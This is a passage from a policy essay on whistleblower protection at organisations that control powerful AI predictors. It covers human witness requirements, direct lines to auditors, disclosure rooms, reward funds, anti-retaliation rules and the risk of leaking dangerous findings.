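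Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). He is an interested party and his claim is second-hand, but frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR in November. Yet the terms for Apollo's evaluators still limit what they can publish from conversations with staff.

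Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who takes a concern to METR may therefore have less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even though METR could understand the concern sooner. The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's answer an important early test.

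### When fewer people know

Automation would weaken this check, as Davidson and colleagues warn, because obedient software would replace people who might refuse an order or expose it. Suppose each person who knows of some misuse has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 92 percent when 50 people know, 40 percent when ten know and 14 percent when three know.

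These figures may exaggerate the loss, because people feel less responsible when others could act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent sought help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had a 31 percent chance of acting, independently, the chance that at least one would act is 84 percent, about the same as for a lone listener. But the participants risked nothing by seeking help, whereas the only person who knows about a director's question can expect him to guess who reported it.

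When only a handful of people run a predictor, even fewer of them are likely to recognise misuse. Answering the cattle-vaccine question described earlier took eight people, counting the technician, security officers, engineers and virologists. Only three of them (the virologist who asked it, the one who approved the wording and the reviewer who released the answer) would have read the question and known enough to recognise misuse. Automating the copying and the settings would remove the other five, who had little to report. Automating the approval and release would remove two of the remaining three. If the chief executive then typed the question himself, nobody else would know about it.

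Custodians would still need people to act on many of the AI's answers, such as builders for a weapon or staff for a propaganda campaign, and those people might talk. But a share trade needs only a broker, who doesn't know where the tip came from, and a custodian may be able to negotiate with a lender alone. The argument about automation therefore applies most strongly to self-dealing, which needs less capable AI than the coups that Davidson and colleagues discuss.

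### Making it safe to speak

A custodian could require a minimum number of human witnesses, such as at least three people from at least two institutions, to read every sensitive question in full. Software could assist them but not replace them. If illness or layoffs left too few readers, sensitive questions would wait.

Staff should each have a direct line to the external auditor. The usage record makes this fairly safe, because a reporter need only give the number of an entry and say why it looks wrong. The auditor can then read the entry on site and use the hashes held by outside witnesses to check whether anyone has rewritten it. If a use left no entry, the reporter could give the machine and the time, and the auditor could check the meters. The custodian's contracts should name the auditor as an authorised recipient, so that reporting to her can't count as mishandling information.

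Some reports need more explanation, for example why an innocent-looking question would help someone make a weapon. A keyholder institution could provide a protected disclosure room with an offline computer and a lawyer who has the necessary clearance. The reporter could write a report and show evidence there but take nothing away. The custodian's head should get no notice of the report, unlike the heads of intelligence agencies when their staff use the direct route to Congress. All staff should have to visit the room regularly, so that a visit doesn't identify the reporter. For 200 researchers, half an hour every three months comes to 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. Even so, if only three people saw the question, the director will suspect all three.

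Because anonymity is so weak, reporters also need some compensation for the risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in many ways. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

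Rewarding staff who report misuse with a percentage of the penalty works badly for a custodian. Misuse to cause harm may bring in no money, and a colleague of someone misusing the AI to trade could earn a larger reward by waiting until the trades grew. A fixed payment from a fund held by the keyholders would avoid both problems. The Senate bill offers no reward.

Penalties for retaliation work only if someone can prove the retaliation happened. US law on financial fraud makes this easier by requiring an employee to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A custodian could go further and let an outside panel decide any case where the employee has made a report in the past year, before the dismissal takes effect. Some people facing a deserved dismissal would make a report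 to gain time, so the panel would have to decide quickly. The panel could also read evidence that the custodian can't publish, which would help a custodian with a genuine reason for the dismissal.

### Leaks of dangerous findings

Making disclosure easier could also lead to leaks of dangerous answers. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had quarrelled with his managers, gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and documents. When WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2017, it said its source wanted a public debate about cyberweapons, but prosecutors later said Schulte wanted revenge. If each of a custodian's 200 researchers had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of publishing a dangerous answer, out of spite or because they believed it was right, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent a year.

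A trusted reporting channel should reduce the number of staff who go public, but it can't stop someone who thinks the auditor has wrongly rejected a report. The custodian's rules could protect a person who publishes the fact of the misuse (who asked, when, and which rule it broke) but not one who publishes the dangerous answer. The public doesn't need to see the predictor's advice to judge a chief executive who used it against a regulator. The distinction fails when the misuse is hiding the answer, for instance if the custodian learned that a widely used drug was killing patients and kept quiet. Publishing that answer would save lives, so the auditor, rather than the custodian, should decide which answers are too dangerous to disclose.
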